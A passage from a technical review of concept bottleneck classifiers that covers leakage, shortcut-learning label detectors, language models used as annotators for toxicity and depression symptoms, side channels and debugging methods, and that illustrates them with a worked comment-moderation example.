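On MPI3D the penalty works as intended, and accuracy falls to about the level of the models with yes-or-no labels. The two remedies are quite different but give almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the labels cannot support a higher one. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowers accuracy by 3 points and removes almost none of the leak. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult when the data are highly varied. Comments and reviews are varied too, so a developer who adds this penalty to a text classifier should measure how much of the leak remains.

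### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, and that it is more sensible to control where the leaked information goes. Real label lists are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every label a task will need. A model that decides only from an incomplete list will often be wrong, and people tend to prefer an accurate model to an interpretable one.

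He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let each label's representation consist of a part $\bar c_j$, which changes when a person corrects the label, and a remainder $r_j$, and let $r$ stand for all the remainders together. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(y; r\mid c) \approx I(y; x\mid c)$$

In words, the remainders contain everything in the text that helps the decision and that the true labels omit. The second condition, localization, requires the information that a label contributes to the decision to sit in the part that a person can change:

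$$I(y;\bar c_j \mid r_j, \hat c_{-j}) \approx I(y; c_j\mid c_{-j})$$

Here $-j$ means all labels except $j$. A comment-moderation classifier with benign leakage might have an insult score that reflects only insults and a separate, unnamed number that indicates whether a comment contains a home address. Correcting the insult label would leave the address information unchanged. The 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 scores fail this condition because setting the insult label to 0 also erases the information about the group name.

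To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second decision loss, which he calculates with every label set to its true value. The decision layer then has to work well when the labels are correct. He suggests that the easiest way for a network to achieve this is to read each label from its proper position and use the remainders for everything else. An experiment gives this hypothesis some support. When he trained a network with the extra loss but without rewarding it for predicting labels, the units reserved for the labels still came to track them moderately well.

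His main demonstration uses the bird photographs with 22 of the usual 112 labels. A model trained with the extra loss and given 500 unnamed numbers beside its labels identified 73.3 percent of the birds. An independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed numbers identified 47.6 percent. The two models predicted the labels almost equally well, and correcting labels by hand improved both models' decisions. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

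These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct by hand. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model decides for the reasons it displays. Five large weights can match while 500 small ones together have more influence on the outcome, and an accuracy difference of nearly 26 points means that the unnamed numbers affect many decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the labels only partly explain a leaky model. He replies that an incomplete list can't fully account for a leak-free model's right answers either, and that the leak-free model is wrong more often. But the leak-free model's explanation covers everything that determined its decision, even when the decision is wrong.

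The test that the defence relies on is also in dispute. Parisini and colleagues studied models that represent each label by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and that receive corrections during training. Correcting a label selects the vector that matches the truth. In two of their five datasets, the matching vectors carried more information about the decision than the others, so a correction could improve the answer by supplying this hidden information as well as the correct label. A model can therefore respond well to corrections partly because its vectors leak information about the decision.

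Espinosa Zarlenga calls the worry about shortcuts legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. He doesn't claim that benign leakage protects against them. This is a large exception for someone who adopts a bottleneck to prevent shortcuts. Both of his conditions allow the unnamed part of a comment moderator to store the name Norwick if the name helps predict which comments people removed in the past. Sufficiency even requires this if the labels don't already contain that information.

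## When the label detector uses the wrong evidence

Premise 3 is that the label detector predicts each label from the evidence that makes it true. The bottleneck design does not enforce this. The detector reads the whole text, and developers train it like any other classifier, so it can learn shortcuts for its labels. A bottleneck can therefore move a shortcut from the decision step to the label detector without removing it.

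### A shortcut with a respectable name

Suppose developers train the comment moderator's "insult" detector on 1,000 annotated comments:

| | Insulting | Not insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Names a group | 450 | 50 |
| Names no group | 50 | 450 |

A detector that labels a comment an insult only when it names a group classifies 900 of the 1,000 comments correctly, or 90 percent. It wrongly labels all 50 harmless comments about groups as insults and misses all 50 insults that name no group. On a site where half of the comments that name a group are insulting, and half of those that don't are too, its accuracy drops to 50 percent.

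Training can favour this detector even when better evidence is available. Suppose the detector can also pick up insulting words, which it finds in 80 percent of insulting comments and wrongly finds in 10 percent of the others, regardless of whether they name a group. Going by the words alone, it would be 85 percent accurate. Now suppose it combines both clues in the best possible way. For a comment that names a group but seems to contain no insulting words, the odds of an insult are

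$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.9} = 2$$

so the best answer is still "insult". For a comment that names no group but does seem to contain insulting words, the odds are $\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1} = 0.89$, so the best answer is "no insult". The most accurate detector for these data gives exactly the same yes-or-no answers as one that reads only the group name.

The user of the moderator sees "insult: yes" next to a harmless comment about Norwick. A developer who inspects the decision layer finds a large weight on insults, which is sensible, and may find no weight on group names. Hard labels don't help, because the yes or no is already wrong. Independent training, which gives some protection against leakage in scores, doesn't help either, because the detector learns from the same annotated comments.

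### Changing parts of a picture that shouldn't matter

The most detailed experiments on this problem use images, where the evidence for a label is usually in a specific part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a label's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. For "tail colour", this is the tail. A detector respects locality if changes outside the region don't change its prediction.

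Their strictest measure searches for the most damaging change outside the region $\mathcal{L}_j$ of label $j$:

$$\max_{x'}\ |g_j(x') - g_j(x)| \quad\text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j$$

They averaged this over the labels, using artificial pictures with a triangle or a square in each position. The shapes varied independently, so the shape in one position did not help predict the shape in another. Networks with three to seven layers all learned to predict every label perfectly. Yet changes elsewhere in the picture could shift a label's score by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. Even in networks trained to resist such changes, the average shift was between 0.6 and 0.9.

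The altered pictures can look unlike anything a detector would process in use, so this result mainly shows that detectors are fragile. In a second, more realistic test, the researchers blacked out either the part of a photograph that a label describes or a part that belongs to an unrelated label. For birds, hiding the described part changed the label's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For everyday scenes, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one example, the detector still predicted the tail colour after the tail was blacked out, presumably from the head and body.

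The annotations may encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, so a detector gets more labels right if it guesses the features of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird.

Raman and colleagues also show mathematically why correlated labels are a problem. Suppose a detector has $s$ clues to a label, all of them values of other labels. Each clue appears in at least a share $\beta$ of the examples, and when it appears, it predicts the label with an error of at most $\alpha$. They derive a bound on the error of a detector that uses only these clues:

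$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

The last term is the chance that an example contains none of the clues, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30 percent of comments and are 95 percent reliable, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} = 0.078$. An "insult" detector that used only these clues, and not the insults themselves, could then be about 92 percent accurate.

More varied training data was the most promising remedy in these experiments. The researchers swapped each picture for another real one with the same value of a label and recorded the largest change in that label's score. Training on more combinations of labels reduced this change, to 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for the photographs once the data included half of the available combinations. By the same reasoning, the developers in the example above need more comments of the two rare kinds,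 harmless ones about groups and insulting ones that name no group.

The paper's advice to use smaller networks is less likely to apply to text classifiers, because the link between depth and fragility disappeared with a different type of network. Some text labels also have no local region to test. For example, "sarcastic" may depend on the whole comment, whereas the evidence for "insult" is often a word or two.

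### Where a detector looks

Saliency maps can also show what a detector relies on. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew them for bird photographs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, although the detectors had predicted these labels correctly. This happened with both independent and joint training, so training the detectors to help the decision can't be the whole explanation.

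The maps are weak evidence by themselves. Margeloiu and colleagues used three methods to draw them and suspected that existing methods may not suit bottleneck models. If a map misses the leg, the fault might be in the map rather than the detector.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this difficulty by building the map into the model. The detector scores every location in a picture for each label, then averages those scores to get the label's overall score. The map therefore shows exactly how much each location contributed, although the features at one location can contain information from elsewhere in the picture. The researchers trained the detector with and without annotations marking the relevant part of each picture, then checked whether the highest-scoring location lay in or near that part.

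On the location test, the hit rate for birds was 98.4 percent with the marked parts and 17.8 percent without them. Species accuracy (85.9 and 86.2 percent) and the label prediction score (32.0 and 32.8) hardly differed. Across six image datasets, leaving out the marked parts lowered the location score by between 35.1 and 80.6 points, while the other two measures changed little. A developer who checked only label and decision accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the detector that used the right part of the image.

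In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a detector can be when it learns from context alone. They trained simple detectors on the internal numbers of an image network, for example to recognise horses. They then collected pictures without horses that the horse detector had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a second detector to tell these from other pictures without horses. The second detector never saw a horse in training. Across 148 labels, detectors trained the second way were 74 percent accurate at recognising the thing itself, compared with 81 percent for ordinary detectors and 50 percent for guessing.

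Part of that 74 percent may be legitimate, since a cow mistaken for a horse shares some features with horses. But the ordinary and the deliberately mistrained detectors relied on similar combinations of internal numbers, which suggests much of the ordinary detectors' accuracy came from context too.

### Pairing detectors with other decision layers

If a label has a stable meaning, a decision layer should work with any detector that predicts it. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tested this by training five bottleneck image classifiers separately on the same data and labels, then pairing each detector with the decision layers of the other four. All five used joint training.

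On bird photographs, swapping made almost no difference. The models identified 70.7 percent of the birds with their own decision layers and 70.2 percent with the others. On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, sorted into five categories, the result depended on $\lambda$, the weight of the label loss. The figures are percentages:

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy, own decision layer | Accuracy, another model's layer | Labels predicted correctly |
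|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

With the lowest weight, each model had learned an encoding that only its own decision layer could use. Its labels were about as accurate as coin flips, although its decisions were almost perfect. Training one detector with five decision layers at once helped somewhat, raising accuracy after a swap from 26.1 to 48.6 percent at $\lambda = 0.1$.

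The test can't detect a shortcut that all the models share. Five "insult" detectors trained on the 1,000 comments above would probably all learn to rely on group names, so they would be interchangeable and equally wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez make a similar point about detectors that learned from correct labels but still recognise "wings" by a blue background. Their bird result is therefore compatible with that of Raman and colleagues, since detectors can agree about a tail's colour because they all infer it from the head. A developer of text classifiers would learn more by swapping in a detector trained on comments from another site, where the same shortcut may not hold.

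### Language models as label detectors

Instead of training a detector, a developer can ask a general language model, "Does this comment insult anyone?" The model hasn't been fitted to the 1,000 comments, so it can't have learned from them that group names go with insults. It may still have learned the same association from other text, and it may apply a label differently than people do. On the fake-news labels, the median correlation between GPT-4 and students was only 0.317.

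For some labels, language models make good annotators. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments that at least 50 people from a given group had each rated as toxic or not. They asked language models what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' ratings, mainly because individual people vary so much. But some models overestimated toxicity, and collecting more estimates from the same model doesn't remove an error they all share. Letting a model reason at length sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply its own standard instead of estimating what people thought.

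Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, measured a shared error of this kind. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test set for hate speech detection, and filled each one with seven groups in turn. Let $e_{tg}$ be 1 if a model misclassifies template $t$ for group $g$, and 0 otherwise. The excess error for a group, with $|T|$ templates and $|G|$ groups, is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\Big(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{h\neq g} e_{th}\Big)$$

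Only the group changes within a template, so the other words can't explain a difference in results between groups. In September 2026, four language models from different developers scored above 95 percent on the full test set, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex didn't close the gap.

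The models' written reasons suggest a cause. Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" and similar sentences as personal dislike, but treated the same wording about other groups as an attack on the group. It did this in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the statement about women but caught the same one about another group. The reasons may not describe what determined the answers, but the answers alone show that the label "attacks a protected group" has a different threshold for women. Changing the group reversed Hy4 Preview's verdict in 10.5 percent of the hateful templates, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash's in only 0.9 percent.

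### Depression symptoms as labels

Symptoms of depression are natural intermediate labels because clinicians already use standard lists of them. Li, Barata and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition*, tested detectors on 324 sentences from Reddit. Annotators had matched each sentence to one of nine symptoms and marked whether the symptom was present or absent. A prompted DeepSeek model chose the right symptom for 80.9 percent of the sentences, and a small model trained on the task chose it for 93.4 percent.

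Deciding whether the symptom was present proved much harder. It was present in 244 of the 324 sentences, so always answering "present" would be right 75.3 percent of the time. The prompted models scored between 71.0 and 74.7 percent. Even the best trained version averaged only 78.0 percent, and in one run it marked the symptom as present in 51 of the 80 sentences where it was absent. These detectors seem to be better at identifying that a sentence is about sleep than at identifying that someone sleeps badly. Some of the annotations may be debatable, since a psychiatrist who reviewed 32 of the model's explanations disagreed with at least one.

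*Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health* (Roy, Surana and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures, with F1 scores of 0.92 for two GPT models that identified depression symptoms in social media posts. To make the answer key, the researchers had another GPT model annotate the posts and kept the annotations that clinicians agreed with. The test therefore probably leaves out cases that GPT models tend to get wrong, so the scores may be too high.

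In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) varied the detector instead of the text. He combined 11 open language models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 "raters", and applied them all to 189 interviews. Most raters scored eight symptoms separately and added up the scores. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variation in these sums, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5 percent. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points.

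Two models can rank patients equally well and still produce very different labels. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people with depression above people without it. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on their own questionnaires, the first would flag 24 and the second 80. A bottleneck classifier can partly correct for this if its decision layer learns from the same detector's scores. When a detector adds a constant $\delta$ to every score, the decision layer can absorb it in its starting value:

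$$w_0 + w(\hat c + \delta) = (w_0 + w\delta) + w\hat c$$

The correction fails if the developer later changes the model or the answer format. It also can't recover hard labels that have already fallen on the wrong side of a cutoff. In Lin's data, adjusting the cutoffs with 40 labelled patients raised accuracy from 61 to 75 percent, but pairs of raters still disagreed on one patient in five.

Lin's results also raise doubts about whether the eight labels measure eight different things. The raters' answers were highly consistent across symptoms, but the most consistent raters were no more accurate than the others. Lin points out that a model can apply one general impression to every symptom, whether or not that impression is right. Only 4 percent of the raters tracked depression significantly better than post-traumatic stress, but the patients' own scores for the two conditions were so closely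 related that this comparison is inconclusive. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) suggests that models may miss symptoms because they weigh them against signs that a person is coping or has support. If so, the label "reports poor sleep" may partly record how well the person seems to be doing overall.

The models in Lin's study are far weaker than the best available in late 2026. Larger models ranked patients better but weren't better calibrated, so a developer can't assume a stronger model will put the cutoff in the right place.

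### Tests for a single label

Three simple tests can check a label detector for text, whether its developers trained it or wrote a prompt.

One way to test whether the detector uses the right evidence is to remove that evidence and score the comment again. Suppose the detector gives "Norwick fans are idiots, and the parking was awful" an insult score of 0.94. Replacing "idiots" with "early" should lower the score sharply, while removing the complaint about parking should barely affect it. If the score stays at 0.91 without "idiots" but falls to 0.12 when "Norwick fans" becomes "they", the detector is relying on the name. Removing the parking complaint serves as a control, because any edit can change the score. Yan and colleagues use the same kind of control for images, removing another part of similar size from the same picture. If a comment contains two insults, the tester has to remove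 both, and someone should check that the edited comment still makes sense.

Wang and Song's excess error works for any label that should apply equally to all groups. Templates make the results easy to compare but cover only a narrow range of sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a way to use real posts, in which a language model replaces the group terms with words of its own choice or from a fixed list. A fixed list gives the tester more control, but some replacements will sound odd or change the meaning, especially with slurs that a group has reclaimed. Swapping one group for another also misses the shortcut in the example at the start of this section, because a detector that predicts "insult" whichever group is named would pass. The test therefore also needs versions that name no group.

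**Write minimal pairs.** The two texts in a minimal pair differ as little as possible, but the label is true of only one. For "insult" and its suspected shortcut, four comments make two pairs:

| | Insulting | Not insulting |
|---|---|---|
| Names a group | Norwick fans are idiots. | Norwick fans are early. |
| Names no group | You are an idiot. | You are early. |

A detector that reads only the group name gets half of these comments right but never both comments in a pair. Random guessing would also get half of the comments right, but it would get a quarter of the pairs right. Scoring whole pairs therefore separates a consistent shortcut from random error. Wang and Song found that pair scoring added little to ordinary accuracy for their four models on standard pairs, so it is most useful when the tester has a particular shortcut in mind.

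For depression symptoms, useful pairs differ in whether the symptom is present, whose it is or when it occurred. "I can't sleep" could be paired with "I can sleep again", "My brother can't sleep" and "I couldn't sleep in 2019". *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) describes a set of 3,132 tweets in which annotators recorded nine symptoms and, separately, whether the writers meant themselves. The set includes only tweets whose original depression labels were very certain, so a detector should do better on it than on ordinary posts.

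A few dozen pairs will expose a strong shortcut but may miss a weak one. A detector that fails 6 percent of pairs has about a 5 percent chance of passing 50 in a row, since $0.94^{50} = 0.045$.

The tester also has to think of the right shortcuts to test. The automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava could help if it used the annotations for one label in place of the final categories. The horse experiment suggests a method that takes less work, in which the tester collects the harmless comments that the detector marks as insulting and trains a simple word-count classifier to tell them from other harmless comments. In the example with 1,000 comments, group names would be the strongest predictors, and the tester would know which pairs to write next.

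## When the list of labels is incomplete or contains bad reasons

Premise 4 is that the list contains every reason the decision should be based on and no others, and premise 5 is that the decision layer gives each reason the weight it should have.

### Missing reasons

A list of labels is *complete* if the text adds nothing to the true labels that would help predict the decision:

$$I(y;x\mid c) = 0$$

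The comment moderator's list fails this condition because it has no label for posting someone's address. Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments contain no insult, threat or group name, but 90 of those 900 are toxic because they reveal someone's address. If the labels determine the decision for the other 100 comments, the text contains an average of 0.42 bits per comment about the decision that the labels omit. A decision layer that receives only true labels must give all 900 comments the same answer because their labels are identical, so it can classify at most 910 of the 1,000 correctly.

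In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on bottleneck classifiers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the missing information either gets lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks into the scores. To avoid both, developers can add a side channel, but then the labels no longer determine the decision and premise 1 fails.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) shortened the label lists of two image datasets to measure how missing labels affect accuracy. Their own model has 20 *free units*, unnamed yes-or-no values that the network can use for anything. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

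| Model | Animals, 9 of 85 labels | Birds, 22 of 112 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the true labels | 76.2 | 84.9 |
| Bottleneck with hard labels | 68.2 | 47.9 |
| Labels and 20 free units | 91.8 | 68.2 |
| End-to-end | 92.5 | 64.8 |

For the animals, 76.2 percent is probably close to the most any decision layer could achieve with nine true labels. Every picture of a species has the same labels, and a weighted sum can score each species by how many labels match its profile, so it should confuse only species that share a profile. The model with free units scores 15.6 points higher, and the extra accuracy must come from outside the true labels. With all 85 labels, the gap between the hard-label bottleneck and the model with free units shrinks to half a point.

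In the bird dataset, the problem is instead that the model misreads labels. The 22 labels would allow 84.9 percent accuracy if the model detected them perfectly, but detection errors reduce the hard-label bottleneck's accuracy to 47.9 percent. The free units in a side channel can also make up for these errors, so they may take over decisions that the labels could have supported.

### Going around the labels

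The simplest side channel computes a second score directly from the text and adds it to the score from the labels:

$$s = w_0 + \sum_j w_j\,\hat c_j + r(x)$$

With the weights used earlier, the comment that reveals an address has a label score of −1.7. If $r(x)$ adds 2.5, the total is 0.8 and the moderator correctly removes the comment. But $r$ could be responding to the address or adding 2.5 whenever a comment contains the word "Norwick", and users would see the same three labels in both cases.

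Other designs give each free unit its own weight in the decision layer, or replace each label's single score with a long vector that can hold unnamed information. Debot and Marra also describe a design in which the decision layer holds a set of readable rules and the side channel selects which one to apply. If the set contains both "toxic if there is a threat" and "toxic if there is no threat", the selection alone can determine the answer, even though each rule is readable.

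A side channel can reduce leakage, because the labels no longer have to carry the missing information, but it doesn't make the detectors rely on the right part of the input. When Raman and colleagues added a side channel to their networks for artificial shapes, changes elsewhere in the picture could still shift the deeper networks' label scores by almost the full range.

Corrections by hand also become less reliable. In the design of *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a label leaves the side channel unchanged. Marcou and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model learn how the free units vary with the labels. With one label and one unit, whose predicted logits are $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$, a correction to $c^{\text{new}}$ changes the unit's expected value to

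$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(r,c)}{\operatorname{var}(c)}\,\big(c^{\text{new}}-\mu_c\big)$$

If the ratio is 0.5 and a user lowers the threat logit by 3, the unit's logit falls by 1.5. The unit still has no name, and the method works well only if the learned covariance is accurate.

### How much of the decision bypasses the labels

Debot and Marra's agreement score most directly measures how much a model relies on its side channel. It compares the model's decisions when the channel is working with its decisions when the channel is held constant. Image models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, even on a task where the labels were sufficient. Penalising disagreement during training helped considerably. In a model that judged from photographs whether a face was young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent, and the largest weights moved from unnamed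 units to labels such as "gray hair".

A high agreement score can mislead when one category is rare. For example, a moderation model might detect toxic comments entirely through its side channel, on a site where 5 percent of comments are toxic. With the side channel held constant, the model might label every comment harmless, and the two runs would still agree on 95 percent of comments. Developers should therefore also calculate agreement on only the comments that the full model removes, which would be zero in this example.

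Correcting labels is a less strict test. Marcou and colleagues found that a model with 20 free units became more accurate as they corrected more labels, while one with 500 hardly changed. Adding Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which trains the model to decide well when every label is correct, made both models respond strongly. But as Debot and Marra note, a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel.

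Developers could also adapt the tests in *CBM-Bench* (2026). The first ranks labels by how much masking each one changes the score of the correct category, then removes them in that order and records how much performance drops. The second starts with every label masked and restores them one at a time. If a model with a side channel still beats guessing after all its labels are removed, the side channel must be responsible. However, leaky labels would do well on both tests, because the tests measure what the label scores contribute, not whether that contribution matches the labels' names.

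Developers can also discourage the model from using a side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* switches off the entire channel at random during training, so that the model learns to decide from the labels where it can. In Debot and Marra's comparison, this reduced the model's dependence on the channel only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Neither method can make up for a decision layer that is too simple to represent the rule. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, models with simple decision layers were accurate only if they depended on the side channel, even though the labels were enough to work out the answer.

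### How bad reasons get onto the list

Completeness is judged against the decisions in the data, so it can require bad reasons, as can Espinosa Zarlenga's sufficiency condition. If past moderators removed harmless comments about Norwick, a complete list has to include a label that captures the club's name.

Programs that write their own lists add such labels readily. Ludan and colleagues' program keeps a label if it improves predictions, which is how labels about only one of the two sentences got onto the SNLI list, and Bhan and colleagues favour labels that matter to an existing classifier. *AnyBottle* chooses from its shortlist the candidate with the highest score

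$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

where $c_j$ contains the candidate's values for all training texts and $R$ is the part of the end-to-end classifier's output that the current labels don't yet explain.

A shortcut can easily score higher than a good reason. Suppose the current labels fail to separate 100 toxic comments from 100 harmless ones. Of the toxic comments, 60 mention the club Norwick and 30 reveal an address. Of the harmless ones, 10 mention Norwick and none reveals an address. The label "mentions Norwick" would classify 150 of the 200 correctly, and "reveals an address" only 130. If $R$ is 0.5 for toxic comments and −0.5 for harmless ones, the formula also gives "mentions Norwick" the higher score, 2.99 to 2.74.

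Better statistics don't solve this. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* uses a language model to propose labels and to estimate in advance which are likely to matter, and it tracks the remaining uncertainty. This can help exclude labels that fit the training data by chance, but the link between Norwick and removal is real in these data, so someone has to decide that it shouldn't count. The bottleneck puts "mentions Norwick" on a list that the developer can read, but it doesn't remove the shortcut.

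### Deleting a bad label

Deleting the label she found may not work, for two reasons given in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025). Other labels may contain the same information, as "provokes rival fans" might if she deletes "mentions Norwick". The model may also have relied on the deleted label so heavily that it never learned to use the better ones.

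The first problem appeared in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. The five most important labels for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After the background labels were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" appeared in the top five instead.

The CBDebug method also begins with a person reading the list and removing the bad labels. The program then uses the detectors for those labels one last time, to score how strongly each training example shows the shortcut. The scores for example $i$ form a vector $v_i$.

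The next step is reweighting. The program makes a copy of the data and shuffles the categories, which breaks any link between them and the removed labels. It trains a classifier $\eta$ to estimate the probability that a given combination of category $y_i$ and scores $v_i$ comes from the shuffled copy. The weight of each example is the corresponding odds:

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}$$

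For example, suppose the data contain 500 toxic comments, of which 450 name a group, and 500 harmless ones, of which 50 do. Shuffling leaves about 250 comments in each of the four combinations. For a toxic comment that names a group, $\eta$ is $250/(250+450) = 0.36$ and the weight is 0.56. For a harmless comment that names a group, $\eta$ is $250/(250+50) = 0.83$ and the weight is 5. After weighting, every combination counts as 250 comments, and naming a group no longer predicts toxicity.

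Each rare comment now counts nine times as much as a common one, so a few examples can dominate the training. CBDebug therefore also augments the data by altering examples, mostly those with low weights, which tend to follow the shortcut. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the category "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the altered and weighted examples.

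Six people carried out the removal step for two kinds of image bottleneck. PIP-Net uses typical image patches as its labels, and Post-hoc CBM uses phrases. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of pictures where a model does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
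| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal alone | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

CBDebug's largest gain in the table is 26.1 percentage points over the original model. In the same case, removal alone lowered accuracy by 11.9 points, while reweighting without augmentation raised it by 29.8. CBDebug's resulting accuracy of 51.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, is about what random guessing between two categories would achieve. The 7.5-point gain for PIP-Net on the same photographs is smaller but leaves a more useful model. When a language model chose the bad labels for a dataset of celebrity faces, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7 to 51.3 percent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2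 to 68.7 percent.

All of these tests used images. The labelling and reweighting steps need only label scores and categories, so they should work on text with little change. Augmentation is harder because inserting "Norwick" into a friendly comment about rival fans may turn it into an insult, so someone would have to check that the original category still applies.

### Penalties when some causes are unknown

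Developers could instead keep all the features and use *regularization*, a penalty on large weights, in the hope that training will drop the shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied when this succeeds. Their decision layer receives known labels $C$ together with features from a pretrained network, which mix unlisted causes $U$ with shortcuts $S$. They assume that $C$ and $U$ include every cause of the outcome, and that the outcome is a weighted sum of these causes plus random noise:

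$$y = \sum_i \beta^c_i C_i + \sum_j \beta^u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

A successful penalty would recover these weights and give every shortcut a weight of zero.

The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights of the unlisted features, can instead favor a shortcut over the real causes. Suppose two unlisted causes should each have a weight of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If a shortcut closely tracks their sum, a single weight of 1 on the shortcut gives almost the same predictions in training, with a penalty of 1.

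An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, can increase a shortcut's weight, although Hong and colleagues state that the penalty can only shrink that weight. Suppose the outcome equals one unlisted cause, a shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with that cause, and both have a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the weights are 1 for the cause and 0 for the shortcut. With a penalty of strength 0.2, they become 0.7 and 0.2, so the sum of squares falls even though the shortcut's weight rises. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' own tests on artificial data, where L1 and L2 both increased reliance on a shortcut that was correlated with unlisted causes.

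The penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut was correlated only with known labels. L1 and L2 don't penalise those labels, so training shifts weight onto them. Regularization is therefore most useful when the list contains the reasons correlated with the shortcut. Another method, which penalises each feature according to its estimated causal effect, succeeded in all three artificial settings. But the researchers had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had practically specified which feature to drop.

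They also tested the penalties on text, using MNLI sentence pairs. Negation words such as "not" appeared in contradictions in the training data but in entailments in the test data. Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced the weight on negation but also made the predictions worse, probably because negation was correlated with useful features. The penalties also depend on the prediction being a weighted sum. With a small neural network in place of the linear model, they failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with known labels.

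### Good reasons with bad weights

Premise 5 can fail even when every label is accurate and belongs on the list. If the site used to report threats to the police and leave the comments up as evidence, the training data would record those comments as "not removed", and the decision layer might learn a weight of −1 for threats instead of 4. The Norwick comment from the first example would then score $-2 + 0.6 - 0.7 + 0.9 = -1.2$ and stay up, partly because it contains a threat.

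A developer who reads the weights would notice that one at once. Correlated labels are harder to interpret. If every threat in the training data comes with an insult and every insult with a threat, the two labels always have the same value $c$, and

$$-2 + 3c + 4c \;=\; -2 + 7c + 0c \;=\; -2 + 0c + 7c$$

These three decision layers, written with the insult weight first, can't be told apart on the training data. For a comment that contains a threat but no insult, they give scores of 2, −2 and 5, so the second leaves the comment up. Its zero weight on the threat label correctly shows that it ignores that label, but not that threats were unimportant in the data. Retraining with a different penalty could divide the weight between the labels differently.

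A strange weight can also be a sensible correction. Suppose the moderator uses logits, and naming a group wrongly adds 2 to the insult score. With $g$ equal to 1 for comments that name a group and 0 for the rest, a decision layer can cancel the error exactly:

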